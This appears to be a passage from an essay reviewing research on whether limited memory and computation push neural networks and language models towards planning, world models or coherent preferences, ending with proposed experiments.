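Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the same tasks to Qwen-3 language models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", it must already be preparing to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Patterns of activity that represent the planned word were present before it wrote "an", and silencing them made "an" less likely. Boosting the same patterns in the middle-sized models corrected many of their mistakes.

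Longer plans were rare. When completing rhyming couplets, the largest model found a rhyme about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen could often make it aim for a different rhyme by changing the model's activity at the end of the first line. But the words it wrote leading up to the new rhyme suited that rhyme no better than its original words did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning takes a lot of a network's resources to implement, and that models learn it only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing their errors.

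A larger model has more memory and does more computation per word, so both limits loosen together. The small models planned less than the larger ones, though one might expect them to plan more if scarcity itself pushed networks towards planning. This fits the view that networks plan when they have enough memory and computation to do so. But training may simply have missed a planning program that would fit in a small model, and a few short language tasks put little pressure on a network to reuse a world model.

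Ghugare and colleagues varied only how much computation their network does. It applies the same block of layers one, five or ten times, so the number of parameters stays the same. On some of the hardest tasks, which involved moving boxes or handling objects, the network performed up to ten times as well with ten repetitions as with one. It also did better on tasks that took more steps than any in training, outperforming the larger conventional network on four of six.

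Better experience was not the main reason for the improvement. In one test, a network with five repetitions did well even though it learned only from the games of a network with one repetition, which had done badly.

They also proved a theorem about the best policy within a time limit, which is closer to a bounded optimum than any trained network is. If one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, there are problems in which the best policy under the tighter limit matches the unbounded optimum on every training task but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. For such problems, the shortage of time makes the best program narrow. The theorem doesn't show that these problems are common.

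A network can need more time without planning, and Ghugare and colleagues did not look for plans inside their networks. In Lights Out, for example, the order of the presses makes no difference, and pressing a switch twice cancels out. On a 4 × 5 board, exactly one set of switches leads to any given target. Whether a switch belongs to that set depends on whether an odd or an even number of certain lights differ from the target. This is the parity function again, and an agent can compute it without predicting what any press will do. Extra repetitions might therefore help with this calculation without involving a world model.

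### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single utility function can explain the choices a language model states across many scenarios. An agent that answered at random would fit badly, because two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices among three options are cycles, so a quarter of its triples would be circular. Mazeika and colleagues report that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. They also examine whether a model values a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes.

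Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a different measure. They ran models on the same task many times and separated the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. With squared errors, their measure of incoherence is

variance / (bias² + variance).

Researchers measured a model's incoherence as the share of its average squared error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 and a model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second is right on average, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. On every task and frontier model they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent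 reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and the researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove this kind of incoherence.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different things. A model with circular preferences may give the same answers on every run, in which case its variance is zero even though no utility function fits its choices. A model could also rank all outcomes consistently and still fail at long tasks in unpredictable ways, as a person with clear goals might.

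Incoherence, as Hägele and colleagues measure it, can also rise while a model improves. If a model's squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and its variance falls from 9 to 3, its total error drops from 18 to 4, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Harder tasks also tend to take longer, so the rise in incoherence with reasoning length doesn't by itself show that longer reasoning causes it.

Neither result shows that limited compute favours coherence. More capable models have mostly been larger, with more memory and computation available. If scarcity pushed agents towards a single ranking because a ranking takes less space, the effect should be clearest in small models that perform as well as larger ones. A rise in coherence with capability fits the opposite idea at least as well, that only a large model has the capacity to be consistent across many questions. It could also mean that better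 models reproduce the values in their training text more faithfully. And since the models only stated their preferences, those preferences may not predict what a model does during a long task, where Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency.

### What an experiment would have to show

An experiment that could favour one view would need to keep a broad family of tasks fixed while changing memory and time separately. It would also need many training runs at each setting, because a single network may perform poorly only because its training failed, as with the large network on Lights Out. To find out whether the best networks plan, researchers would have to alter the networks' internal predictions, as Bush and colleagues did, and not just check whether a classifier can detect them.

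The view that scarcity favours models predicts that the best-scoring networks will depend more on a stored model as memory shrinks and time stays the same. Damaging the model should reduce their scores by a larger share, and networks without one should be the first to fall behind. The best small networks should also have fewer cycles in their preferences than larger networks with the same score. The view that scarcity favours heuristics predicts that the best networks will stop planning as the limits tighten, with little loss in score, even when the tasks are too varied for a single trick like following the left wall.

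Training a network of ordinary size may always miss a better program, because there are too many programs to test. A small enough machine allows researchers to test every one. An automaton with four states, two possible observations and two actions has 4⁸ × 2⁴, or about a million, possible programs. A computer can score all of them on a set of tasks and find the bounded optimum. Researchers could then train networks under the same limits, count how often training finds the best program, and check whether the other programs it finds contain more or less of a world model than the best one.
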